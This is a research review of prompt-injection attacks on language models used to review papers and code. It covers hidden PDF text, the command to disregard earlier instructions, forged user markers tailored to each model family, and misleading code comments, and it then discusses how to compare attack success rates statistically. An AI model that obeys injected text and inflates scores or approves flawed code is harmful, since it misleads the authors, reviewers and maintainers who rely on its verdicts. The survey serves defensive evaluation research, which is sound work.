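The promotion rate was 67.1% with the command to disregard earlier instructions and 77.2% without it. The sample is too small to be sure that the command weakened the attack, but there is no sign that it helped. An attacker who opens with this familiar command may gain nothing and make the text easier to detect.

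The wording that raised every score to at least 8 reduced the number of weaknesses in only 27.8% of reviews. A reviewer could therefore receive a high score along with the usual list of problems. Li and colleagues also report fewer weaknesses in 33% to 38% of reviews by GPT-5.4 mini, and suggest that hidden text can soften a review without changing its score. This evidence is weak because they counted only the reviews with fewer weaknesses, not those with more. A model that lists three weaknesses one time and four the next would produce a similar result by chance.

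On Gemini, this attack worked best when the command was at the bottom of the paper, possibly because the model then read it shortly before writing the review. But Torrielli and colleagues found that earlier text had more influence, so no position seems to work best for every model and text.

Repeating the command never worked better than a single copy, and the differences are small enough to be chance. Collu and colleagues found the opposite with GPT-4o, using hidden text that asked the model to mention an irrelevant theorem as a telltale sign. Placing the text on every page instead of only the first raised the success rate from 5% to 80% for one paper and from 65% to 88% for another. Repetition may help most when a single copy is easy to overlook. It made no significant difference for another of their hidden texts, which made the model abandon the review almost every time even with a single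 copy.

In the theorem test, the success rate also depended heavily on the paper and the review prompt. Across 26 papers, it ranged from 3% to 80%. Collu and colleagues looked at the two extremes and found that the theorem was more plausible in the paper with the 80% rate, which was more theoretical. The average success rate ranged from 17% to 65% across four review prompts. The choice of review prompt made much less difference for the texts that asked for high scores.

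It is unclear which Gemini model produced the factor test results. The percentages correspond to 79 papers, the number of ICLR 2023 papers that Gemini 2.5 Flash had scored below 8. The published share for Gemini 3 Flash implies about 88. Li and colleagues also give an overall promotion rate of 70.89% for Gemini 3 Flash. That is higher than the model's rate for any of the three conferences, so it can't be their average, but it matches the ICLR 2023 rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two models had similar rates in the main experiment, so a mix-up would not change the conclusions much.

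### Whether the text reaches the model

None of these factors matter if the software that reads the PDF drops the hidden text. Keuper tested whether it does by placing a sentence before a paper's title in ordinary black type, in white type and in tiny type. He inspected the output of the PDF conversion tools. For the chat services, he uploaded the file and asked a question that the model could answer only if it had received the sentence.

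| PDF reader | Black text | White text | Tiny text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Gemini chat service | Kept | Lost | Lost |
| PyMuPDF | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Mistral OCR, given the PDF | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Mistral OCR, given an image | Kept | Lost | Lost |

The two rows for Mistral OCR, a document reader, are the cleanest comparison because the tool is the same. It kept the hidden text when it received the PDF and lost it when it received an image of the page. Reading pages as images should also defeat the font trick that Li and colleagues used, because the image would show the copyright notice. A filter that only deletes white text would miss that trick. But character recognition makes mistakes and can lose some of the paper's content.

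Keuper concluded that Gemini's chat service seemed to read pages as images. If so, hidden text should have no effect there, yet Torrielli and colleagues later reported that Gemini followed hidden instructions in 86% of their trials. Collu and colleagues also succeeded with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they used by hand through the chat service a few months before Keuper published his test. When they asked whether a word from the hidden text appeared in the PDF, the reply was yes. One of their hidden texts also included an instruction to replace certain letters with lookalikes from another alphabet, and 63% of Gemini's reviews contained these lookalikes. None of the clean reviews did, so the hidden text must have reached the model in at least those cases.

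The studies may conflict because Google changed how the service reads PDFs, or because the service treats files differently depending on their size or layout. Keuper's test could also be wrong about Gemini, because a model that has received a sentence can still fail to report it when asked. No two of these studies tested the same file in the same week, so the conflict remains unresolved. High rates for Gemini models accessed through an API, as in Li and colleagues' study, don't necessarily conflict with Keuper's result, because the chat service may prepare files differently.

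Changing the PDF reader does not necessarily prevent prompt injection. Collu and colleagues tested three hidden texts on ChatPDF, a service that extracts a PDF's text with its own software and passes it to OpenAI's models. For each hidden text, they uploaded two papers three times each. Two of the hidden texts worked in all six uploads, and the third worked in five.

### Text suited to the target model

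The imitation markers in Collu and colleagues' texts differ between model families, so an attacker benefits from knowing which model a reviewer uses. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), forged labels can work because models learn in training to give more weight to text with a trusted label.

Collu and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o by removing only the imitation markers from two of their texts. The text that made the model abandon the review worked in every trial with the markers, and without them it worked in 93% of trials on one paper and 80% on the other. For the text that asked for lookalike letters, removing the markers cut the success rate from 90% to 0% on the first paper and from 95% to 5% on the second. An unusual request seems to need to look as if it came from the user, while a sufficiently alarming text can distract the model even if it doesn't.

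The markers for GPT-4o also worked on o3, another OpenAI model, but not on models from other companies. The attacks did poorly in initial tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the researchers found markers that suited it better. Even with those markers, the attacks that asked for a good review had less effect on Gemini than on o3.

| Average rating out of 10 | Clean run | Stated preference for acceptance | Role of a favourable reviewer |
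|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 6.40 | 9.39 | 8.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.23 | 7.78 | 8.19 |

The first text worked better than the second on o3 but worse on Gemini. On o3, the first achieved 83% of the possible increase and the second 51%. On Gemini, they achieved 20% and 35%. Both models reviewed the same two papers, so differences between papers can't explain the reversal. However, the markers for Gemini were a guess, and better ones might have narrowed the gap.

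The results for Claude Sonnet 4 show most clearly how much knowledge of the target helps an attacker. Because of usage limits, the researchers tested this model only with the attack that makes a model abandon its review. Their existing texts never worked, and neither did dozens of other markers. They then studied the published instructions for an earlier Claude model and wrote a text with a similar structure, which succeeded in all 40 trials. The new text differed from the old ones in more than its markers, so the increase from 0% to 100% measures the effect of the whole adaptation. The researchers arrived at this text after a long search, but they kept it fixed during the 40 trials.

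An attacker who doesn't know which model will review a paper can include texts for several models. Collu and colleagues put their three versions of this attack, one for each company's models, on every page of two papers. The attack still worked every time on GPT-4o and Claude, and in 43% of trials on Gemini, compared with 35% for the Gemini version alone. Combining the versions therefore didn't weaken the attack. However, this attack only stops a review, and three competing requests for a good score might interact differently. The attacker also has to prepare a working text for each model family.

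### Fifteen attack types on thirteen models

In *When Reject Turns into Accept*, Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues (2025) tested 15 types of hidden text on 13 models, which shows whether the same attacks work best on every model. Some types disguised the instruction with misspellings, symbols or foreign languages. Others presented the review as a different task, such as completing a form or solving a puzzle, and the rest invented evidence or endorsements for the paper. The researchers placed each text in tiny white type at the end of the last page and converted the PDF with software that kept the hidden text.

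The eight open models reviewed 200 documents: 125 rejected papers, 45 accepted ones and 30 conference templates with no scientific content. The five commercial models reviewed 50 of these. A model scored each document on seven criteria, for a total of up to 35 points, and more than 20 counted as an acceptance. The table shows the largest and smallest changes in each model's acceptance rate across the 15 types, in percentage points.

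| Model | Largest change | Most successful type | Smallest or most negative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 22B | +86.3 | Disguised instruction | −11.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +81.6 | Logic puzzle | −8.9 |
| Falcon 3 10B | +66.8 | Disguised instruction | −33.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | +47.7 | Disguised instruction | +2.8 |
| gpt-oss 20B | +46.9 | Logic puzzle | −2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +38.6 | Disguised instruction | −14.1 |
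| Qwen3 30B | +37.5 | Misspelled instruction | 0.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B | +35.4 | Eleven types equally | +2.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +13.0 | Symbols and role-play | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +4.0 | Four types equally | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +2.0 | Two types equally | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini | 0.0 | – | 0.0 |

The effect of the same text varies widely between models. The misspelled instruction raised the acceptance rate by 85.1 points for Mistral Small and by 1.2 points for Llama 3.1. Model size doesn't explain the differences, since Gemma 3 was far more vulnerable than Qwen3, which is similarly large. Testing a single attack can therefore give a misleading ranking of models. Qwen3 would look immune in most of these tests, but one type of attack raised its acceptance rate by 37.5 points.

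False claims had mixed effects. Citing invented studies raised acceptance by 27 to 69 points in six of the eight open models, but falsely claiming official backing lowered it for Falcon, Llama, Mistral Small and gpt-oss. A forged message from an authority had been very effective in LongPIBench, but that message also contained orders and a threat, while the official backing in this study was only a claim about the paper's importance.

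Tulu 3 may not have responded to the content of the attacks. Eleven types of attack raised its acceptance rate by exactly the same amount, which would happen if it had accepted about 65% of the documents in the clean run and all of them under attack. Sahoo and colleagues think its reasoning broke down and it gave a default verdict. They did not test harmless text of similar length in the same place, so the extra text alone could explain some of the increase.

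They also propose a vulnerability score that gives more weight to serious errors:

V = 0.2 × S + 0.4 × F + 0.4 × R

S is the increase in the paper's total divided by 35, or zero if the total falls. F measures the change in verdict, and is 1 for a jump from the lowest verdict to the highest, 0.9 when a rejection becomes an acceptance, 0.4 when the verdict moves into or out of the borderline category, and 0.1 for a smaller step up. R is the total under attack divided by 35, multiplied by 1 for an empty template, 0.6 for a rejected paper and 0.1 for an accepted one.

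If an attack raises a rejected paper from 14 points to 21, S is 0.2, F is 0.9 and R is 0.36, so V is 0.544. If a lenient model gives the same paper 21 points both with and without the attack, S and F are zero but R is still 0.36, so V is 0.144. V is above zero even though the hidden text had no effect, because the score combines susceptibility to the attack with leniency. The weights are the researchers' own judgement of how serious each error is, so the acceptance rates are better evidence of what the attacks did.

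The commercial models changed few verdicts, and their average scores hardly moved. The largest average increase was 2.54 points out of 35, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sahoo and colleagues say that GPT-5 mini has a "safety tax" for being smaller than GPT-5, but the largest increases they cite for it are less than 2 points, and neither model accepted any more papers. They also suggest that models trained to follow complex instructions are more vulnerable to attacks that look like puzzles, but GPT-5 resisted the same attacks, which counts against this as a general rule.

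Sahoo and colleagues' hidden texts raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's acceptance rate by at most 4 percentage points, although the plain command that Li and colleagues used promoted around two thirds of the model's low-scoring papers. One possible reason for Gemini's apparent resistance is that Sahoo and colleagues told the models to start by assuming that a paper should be rejected and to lower their initial scores. They also used different papers and hidden texts, so isolating the effect of the strict prompt would require testing both prompts on the same papers with the same hidden text.

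## Comparing rates across studies

Sahoo and colleagues' results for Gemini 2.5 Flash differ so much from Li and colleagues' partly because the two groups measured different things. Sahoo and colleagues measured the change in the share of all documents that the model accepted, while Li and colleagues measured the share of papers scored below 8 that rose to 8 or more. Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions under which comparing success rates makes sense. Their examples are jailbreaks, in which a user tries to make a model answer a request it should refuse, but the conditions apply equally to injected text.

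### What a fair comparison requires

Researchers usually use a success rate to estimate how often an attack would work on other papers, programs or requests of the same kind. The first condition for comparing two rates, conceptual coherence, is that the quantities they estimate must be worth comparing. Chouldechova and colleagues give the analogy of a medical trial. If the two-year survival rate on a new treatment is higher than the three-year survival rate on an old one, that doesn't show the new treatment is better, and adding patients to the trial would not fix the comparison.

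Jailbreak researchers have made a similar mistake. One team reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival on the same model. The team sampled 392 answers to each request for its own method and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, but sampled only one answer to each request for the rival.

Researchers have to state what counts as a success, which goals the attacker might have, and the attack conditions, such as the number of attempts, to make clear what a rate estimates. The goals are easy to overlook. Chouldechova and colleagues object to claims that a model is more vulnerable to requests about one subject than another, because nobody has matched the difficulty of the requests. The same objection applies to comparing code review with peer review. Missing an obvious flaw in a 30-line program and accepting a mediocre paper are errors that differ in size,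 and no common scale exists for them.

The second condition is measurement validity, which means that each published rate must accurately measure the quantity it stands for. Scoring errors can break this condition. Let α be the true success rate, T the share of real successes that the scoring method recognises, and E the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the published rate will be:

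ASR = T × α + E × (1 − α)

Suppose an attack succeeds half the time on each of two systems, and the scoring method is 80% accurate on both. If the method counts 90% of successful attacks and 30% of failed attacks as successes on one system, the published rate will be about 60%. If it counts 76% and 16% on the other, the published rate will be about 46%. The scoring alone produces this 14-point gap between two equally vulnerable systems.

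The scoring method can even reverse the ranking of two models. In a jailbreak study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, scoring by fixed rules gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When ChatGPT scored the attacks instead, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

The formula also applies to Thornton's keyword scoring, which counts an answer as a detection even if it names the flaw only to deny that it exists. Suppose comments cut real detection from 90% to 80%, and half of the newly fooled answers do this. The measured rate would fall only to 85%, hiding half of the drop. If such answers were as common in the main attack as among answers to Thornton's more elaborate comments (1 in 14), they could hide a drop larger than the 5 points he considers important.

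Using the same procedure does not guarantee a fair comparison. If a developer has trained a model on a benchmark's questions, the benchmark no longer measures the same thing for that model. Similarly, a model that has learned to recognise a well-known hidden command will do well on a test that uses only that command. Fair comparisons can also use different procedures. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of measuring toxic speech in English and French, which takes different tests built on one definition. Collu and colleagues' imitation markers suited one company's models but failed on others, so fitting the injected text equally well to each model may be fairer than using one text for all.

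### Small samples and rare successes

Even a valid comparison needs enough trials. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much can be learned from a red-team test, in which people or programs attack a system to find its flaws. If each attack succeeds with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance that all n attacks fail is (1 − p)^n. With a true success rate of 1 in 1,000, a test of 520 trials has a 59% chance of recording no successes.

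Zero successes set an upper limit on the true rate but do not show that it is zero. At 95% confidence, 520 attempts without a success rule out rates above 0.57%, and 299 are enough to rule out a rate of 1%. Sahoo and colleagues tested GPT-5 on only 50 documents, and none of their 15 attack types raised its acceptance rate. Even if every document gave the attack a chance to succeed, 50 failures of one type would rule out only rates above 5.8%. That limit may be low enough for a conference, but it is too high for a company whose coding agent could leak its passwords.

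Comparing two systems' success rates takes many more trials than setting a limit on one system's rate. Kaur calculates that a study needs about 3,700 trials per system for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%. The same proportional fall takes fewer trials to detect when the rates are higher. By a standard formula, distinguishing 10% from 5% takes about 435 trials per system.

These numbers are valid only if the trials are independent. Repeated reviews of one paper, or tests on a hundred programs built from a few templates, provide less information than the same number of independent trials. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials in each group and ρ is the correlation between trials in the same group. Choi and colleagues had each model review each version of a manuscript 30 times per condition. If ρ were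 0.5, the divisor would be 15.5, and the 120 reviews of four versions would be equivalent to about 8 independent ones.

An attack that succeeds often can still be useless for comparing systems. Kaur gives the example of an attack that works 90% of the time on an unsafe system and 85% on an acceptable one. Five failures in a row lower the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of only 7.6. If the attack worked 90% of the time on unsafe systems and 10% on acceptable ones, a single failure would lower the odds by a factor of nine. In Keuper's experiment, five models accepted 99% or 100% of papers when he added praise, so their acceptance rates under that attack don't show which of the five is safest.

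### Three rates from Thornton's data

The choice of rate matters even within a single experiment. For each model, Thornton published how many flaws it found in bare code, how many of those it missed when he added misleading comments ("lost"), and how many it found only with the comments ("gained"). The last three columns below, calculated from these counts, give the raw rate, the net change and the flip rate. The attacker wants the model to miss the flaw, so a negative net change means the comments helped the defender.

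| Model | Found in bare code | Lost | Gained | Missed with comments | Net change (points) | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95 of 100 | 1 | 0 | 6% | +1 | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92 of 99 | 3 | 2 | 8% | +1 | 3.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91 of 99 | 4 | 4 | 8% | 0 | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89 of 100 | 1 | 5 | 7% | −4 | 1.1% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 72 of 75 | 5 | 2 | 8% | +4 | 6.9% |
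| Llama 3.3 70B | 72 of 100 | 12 | 11 | 29% | +1 | 16.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70 of 100 | 10 | 12 | 28% | −2 | 14.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53 of 100 | 12 | 17 | 42% | −5 | 22.6% |

Llama found 72 flaws in bare code. When misleading comments were added, it missed 12 of those and found 11 others, a net drop of 1 point but a flip rate of 16.7% (12 of 72). DeepSeek-Coder-V2 found 5 more flaws with the comments than without them, yet it missed 12 of its original 53, a flip rate of 22.6%. From the same DeepSeek-Coder-V2 answers, Thornton could have reported that the attack succeeded 42% of the time, that it succeeded 22.6% of the time, or that it backfired.

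The flip rates do not show that the comments caused the flips. Suppose that comments have no effect, and that a model finds flaw i with probability pᵢ each time it reads the program. The chance that it finds the flaw in the first run and misses it in the second is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and the chance of the reverse is the same. Random variation therefore produces equal numbers of losses and gains on average, which gives a positive flip rate but a net change near zero. Llama's 12 losses and 11 gains fit this pattern, as do Qwen's 10 and 12.

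Random variation could explain all of Llama's flips, though, only if the model were very inconsistent. The product pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is at most 0.25, which it reaches when both verdicts are equally likely. Expecting 11 or 12 losses would take about 46 such programs out of 100, or more if the model favored one verdict on some of them. Another possibility is that any added text, even if harmless, shifts some verdicts.

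A study needs two controls to separate these explanations. One repeats the clean run on identical input to measure random variation. The other adds harmless comments of similar length to measure the effect of any extra text. Thornton tested neutral comments, but only on the commercial models, where few verdicts changed anyway.

### Repeated attempts

If one attempt succeeds 5% of the time and attempts are independent, at least one of ten succeeds in 40% of cases, and at least one of fifty in 92%. The same attack can therefore look weak in a study that allows one attempt and highly effective in a study that allows fifty. These figures also assume that every item is equally vulnerable. The table shows three invented sets of items with the same average success rate per attempt.

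| How the 5% arises | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every item has a 5% chance | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| Half the items have a 10% chance, half have none | 5% | 33% | 50% |
| One item in 20 always succeeds, the rest never do | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Real attempts can also depend on one another. A model with little randomness will usually give the same answer to the same text, so resubmitting it adds almost nothing, and the simple formula overestimates the attacker's chance of success. If the attacker reads each rejection and revises the text, the odds improve over successive attempts, and the formula underestimates the chance of success. Maintainers may also notice the repeated submissions and block the account, which would end the series early.

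Chouldechova and colleagues found the effect of unequal items in an experiment with two Llama 2 chat models. They sent each of 100 harmful requests 49 times at various randomness settings. The average success rate per attempt stayed at about 20% except at the highest settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once rose with the randomness. More randomness had moved many requests from almost no chance of success to a small one, which has little effect on a single attempt but makes at least one success in 49 much more likely.

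Kaur warns against treating the steps of an adaptive attack as separate trials. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial. To run an independent second trial, the expert would have to start again with no memory of the first. By this reasoning, the attacks by Alexopoulos and colleagues on 33 code changes are 33 trials, however many revisions each one took.

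Random misses also accumulate over repeated attempts. If Llama's losses were pure chance and each of its 72 flaws had the same 16.7% risk of being missed, ten clean reruns would miss 84% of them at least once. *ALIBI* counts an attack as successful if any of up to 60 attempts succeeds. Under a rule like that, a researcher could mistake random misses for successful attacks.

### Two explanations for one null result

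Thornton gives two reasons why his comments failed when other attacks had succeeded. First, a model can check whether code contains a vulnerability, whereas the merit of a paper is a matter of judgement, which outside text can sway more easily. Second, comments directly influence the code a model writes, but when the model inspects existing code, they have to override the evidence in the code itself.

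His summary conflates the two tasks by attributing success rates of 75% to 100% to code generation. The 75.92% rate comes from code generation, but the 100% rate comes from Keuper's paper reviews, in which the models wrote no code. When the tasks are considered separately, neither explanation accounts for all three results.

| Task | Can someone check the answer? | Does the model judge existing material? | Result that Thornton cites |
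|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Yes, by testing the code | No | 75.92% success |
| Reviewing papers | Mostly not | Yes | Up to 100% success |
| Finding flaws in code | Yes | Yes | No significant effect |

The three results fit the rule that a model resists injection when it inspects existing material and the answer is checkable. Checkability alone doesn't explain them, because models should then also resist when they write code, where a buffer overflow is an error regardless of any nearby comment. Nor does inspecting existing material, because models should then resist when they review papers. But there is only one experiment for each task, so the results would fit a rule based on any other feature unique to Thornton's experiment equally well, and it has several.

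| | Zeng and colleagues | Keuper | Thornton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected text | Meaningless strings | Praise and a request for high scores | Mostly false claims about the code |
| Optimisation | Algorithm with access to the same models | None | None |
| Position | Comment in a looked-up answer | Before the paper, in the user's message | Comments in the code under review |
| Models | Mistral 7B and CodeLlama 7B | Ten, from small open models to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Eight, from a 16B open model to Claude Opus 4.6 |
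| Rate | Raw, for strings that had already worked | Raw acceptance rate | Change from the clean run |

Only one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, appears in both Keuper's and Thornton's experiments. The two results are close when measured Thornton's way, as the change in the overall rate. Keuper's injected praise raised the model's acceptance rate by only 6 points, and Thornton's comments did not change its miss rate. The results differ much more in flip rate, the share of individual verdicts that the injected text reversed. In Keuper's experiment, the model accepted essentially every paper it had rejected in the clean run, while in Thornton's it stopped detecting only 4 of 91 flaws. Keuper's disparaging text made the model reject every paper, which confirms that injected text could control its verdicts.

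So the metric explains only part of the contrast, since a real difference remains on this model. That difference may have nothing to do with checkability, because Keuper told the model what to do, in a place where users give instructions, while Thornton mostly made claims about the code.

### Evidence that checkable tasks resist better

A fairer test uses the same attacks and models on several tasks. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2025) reports such a test, with injections in the material the models evaluated. Across four attack methods, the success rate was 33% to 52% for code review and 50% to 69% for predicting which of several answers people prefer. The rate for code review was 16 to 25 percentage points lower with each method.

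This is the best evidence for an effect of the task, though success rates of up to 52% are far from Thornton's null result. The effect also may not come from checkability. Rates for MT-Bench, a set of general chatbot questions, were only 3 to 4 points above those for code review, even though MT-Bench includes writing and role-play, which have no single correct answer. Nobody had matched the tasks for difficulty either, which is the problem Chouldechova and colleagues describe.

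*Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) offers indirect support, since it tested ordinary changes to a question's wording and format rather than attacks. On a scale where 1 means that a model always gives the same answer, consistency averaged 0.849 for objective questions and 0.787 for subjective ones, and the gap appeared in all four model families. The gap was largest when the answer options were reordered, which lowered consistency to 0.485 for objective questions and 0.328 for subjective ones. These results suggest that a model's opinions are less stable than its factual answers, so some of the flips in paper reviews may reflect unstable verdicts rather than models following the injected instructions.

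Results for fixed attacks on code review also fit this explanation. Reviewers rejected nearly all the templates that Alexopoulos and colleagues wrote, often because the code contradicted the description. The fixed comment in *ALIBI* changed only 9% of verdicts.

### Evidence against

Whatever protection checkability gives, adaptive attackers often got past it on the same tasks. Revised descriptions got 32 of 33 harmful changes approved, and the revised comments in *ALIBI* beat every detector more than 90% of the time on null-pointer flaws. Both are any-of-k rates, which count an attack as successful if any attempt works, but a single rerun of an approved description still succeeded about 70% of the time.

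Thornton cites a contrary result from *CodeCrash* (Lam and colleagues, 2025). Misleading comments, names and documentation lowered models' performance on code reasoning by an average of 23.2%, although answers about what code does are at least as checkable as answers about its security. He suggests that models trained for security may resist better, and that finding vulnerabilities relies on recognising known patterns. Security training can't explain his own result, because he tested mostly general-purpose models. The second suggestion is more plausible, but it attributes the resistance to the models' familiarity with those patterns rather than to how checkable the answers are.

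Some models also resist injection when the task requires judgement. Li and colleagues' hidden command never raised a low-scoring paper to an 8 with GPT-5.4 mini, and Sahoo and colleagues' attacks left GPT-5's acceptance rate unchanged. Thornton mentions a possible reason unrelated to the task: developers train newer models to give the user's instructions priority over outside text. Such training would help with papers as well as code, at least against open commands.

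Even when an answer can be checked, a model may not have checked it. *Trusting the Tool* cites work showing that models often support correct vulnerability verdicts with invented or unverifiable reasoning. It also cites a study of code smells (signs of poor design) in which models accepted false premises from the prompt unless asked to reason from the evidence first.

### Checking the claim rather than the answer

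*ALIBI* suggests a narrower version of Thornton's explanation that fits more of the evidence. Attack success may depend on whether the model can check the attacker's claim against the material it is given, rather than on whether the task has a correct answer. In one *ALIBI* experiment, a detector correctly concluded that a function was dangerous unless another function, defined elsewhere, copied some data. The attacker's comment claimed that it did, and the detector changed its verdict. The question had a correct answer, but the detector could not determine it from the code it was given.

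This would also explain why comments did so little in Thornton's experiment. He wrote short, self-contained programs and confirmed that static analysis tools could detect every flaw, so the evidence was usually visible in the code. One exception is a Java program whose flaw lies in a multi-step permission check that depends on unstated conditions. It accounts for 3 of the 14 cases in which a commercial model missed a flaw only with the misleading comments, which fits this explanation, though one program is weak evidence.

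The narrower version does not explain every result. Thornton's comments also included claims that a model could not check, such as that a separate system filters out dangerous input, and they still had no significant effect. In *ALIBI*, the attacker chose claims to fill a gap in the detector's reasoning, so an uncheckable claim may work only if it addresses the specific reason the model reported the flaw. Alexopoulos and colleagues' results are harder to explain. Claude Code could find the original fix by searching the project's files and history, but it still approved all 17 changes after revision.

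### An experiment that isolates the task

To test checkability, researchers could keep the models, material and injected text the same and change only the question. They could collect several hundred pull requests, half of them with a known flaw, and ask in some runs whether the change contains that type of flaw and in others whether it is good enough to merge. For papers, they could plant a mismatch between the sample sizes in the abstract and the methods section in half of them, then ask either whether the two sizes match or whether the paper deserves acceptance. All four questions would take a yes or no answer in the same format.

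The injected text would have to suit every question, such as a false statement that experts have checked the material and found it sound. A separate set of runs could openly command the model to give the favourable answer. Each model would also need two clean runs and a run with harmless text of the same length. If checkability protects models, the injected text should change fewer answers to the checkable question than to the other question, for both code and papers. If models are more careful with code, it should change fewer answers to both code questions than to either paper question.

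Uncertain verdicts flip more easily, so the questions must also be about equally hard. Otherwise, judgement questions could look vulnerable just because they produce less certain answers. Researchers could select items so that the questions have similar flip rates between the two clean runs, then subtract those rates from the flip rates under attack. For each question, distinguishing a flip rate of 10% from one of 20% takes about 200 items that the model judged against the attacker in the clean run. Correcting for noise adds uncertainty, so the corrected comparison needs more items.

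Researchers could use the same material to test the difference between generation and detection. They would remove the flawed function from each program, leave the misleading comment in place, and ask the model to write the function. They would then check its code for the flaw and compare the result with that of a run using a neutral comment. To include adaptive attackers, they could allow the same number of revisions for each question, freeze the final text, and try it once in a fresh run.

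A smaller experiment could test the narrower explanation, that a model resists false comments when it can check them against the code. A detector would read the same function and false comment twice, once without the code that disproves the comment and once with it. If the comment fooled the detector only when that code was missing, then being able to check the comment protects the detector. If the comment worked equally well both times, giving code review tools access to more of the project would do little to stop such attacks.
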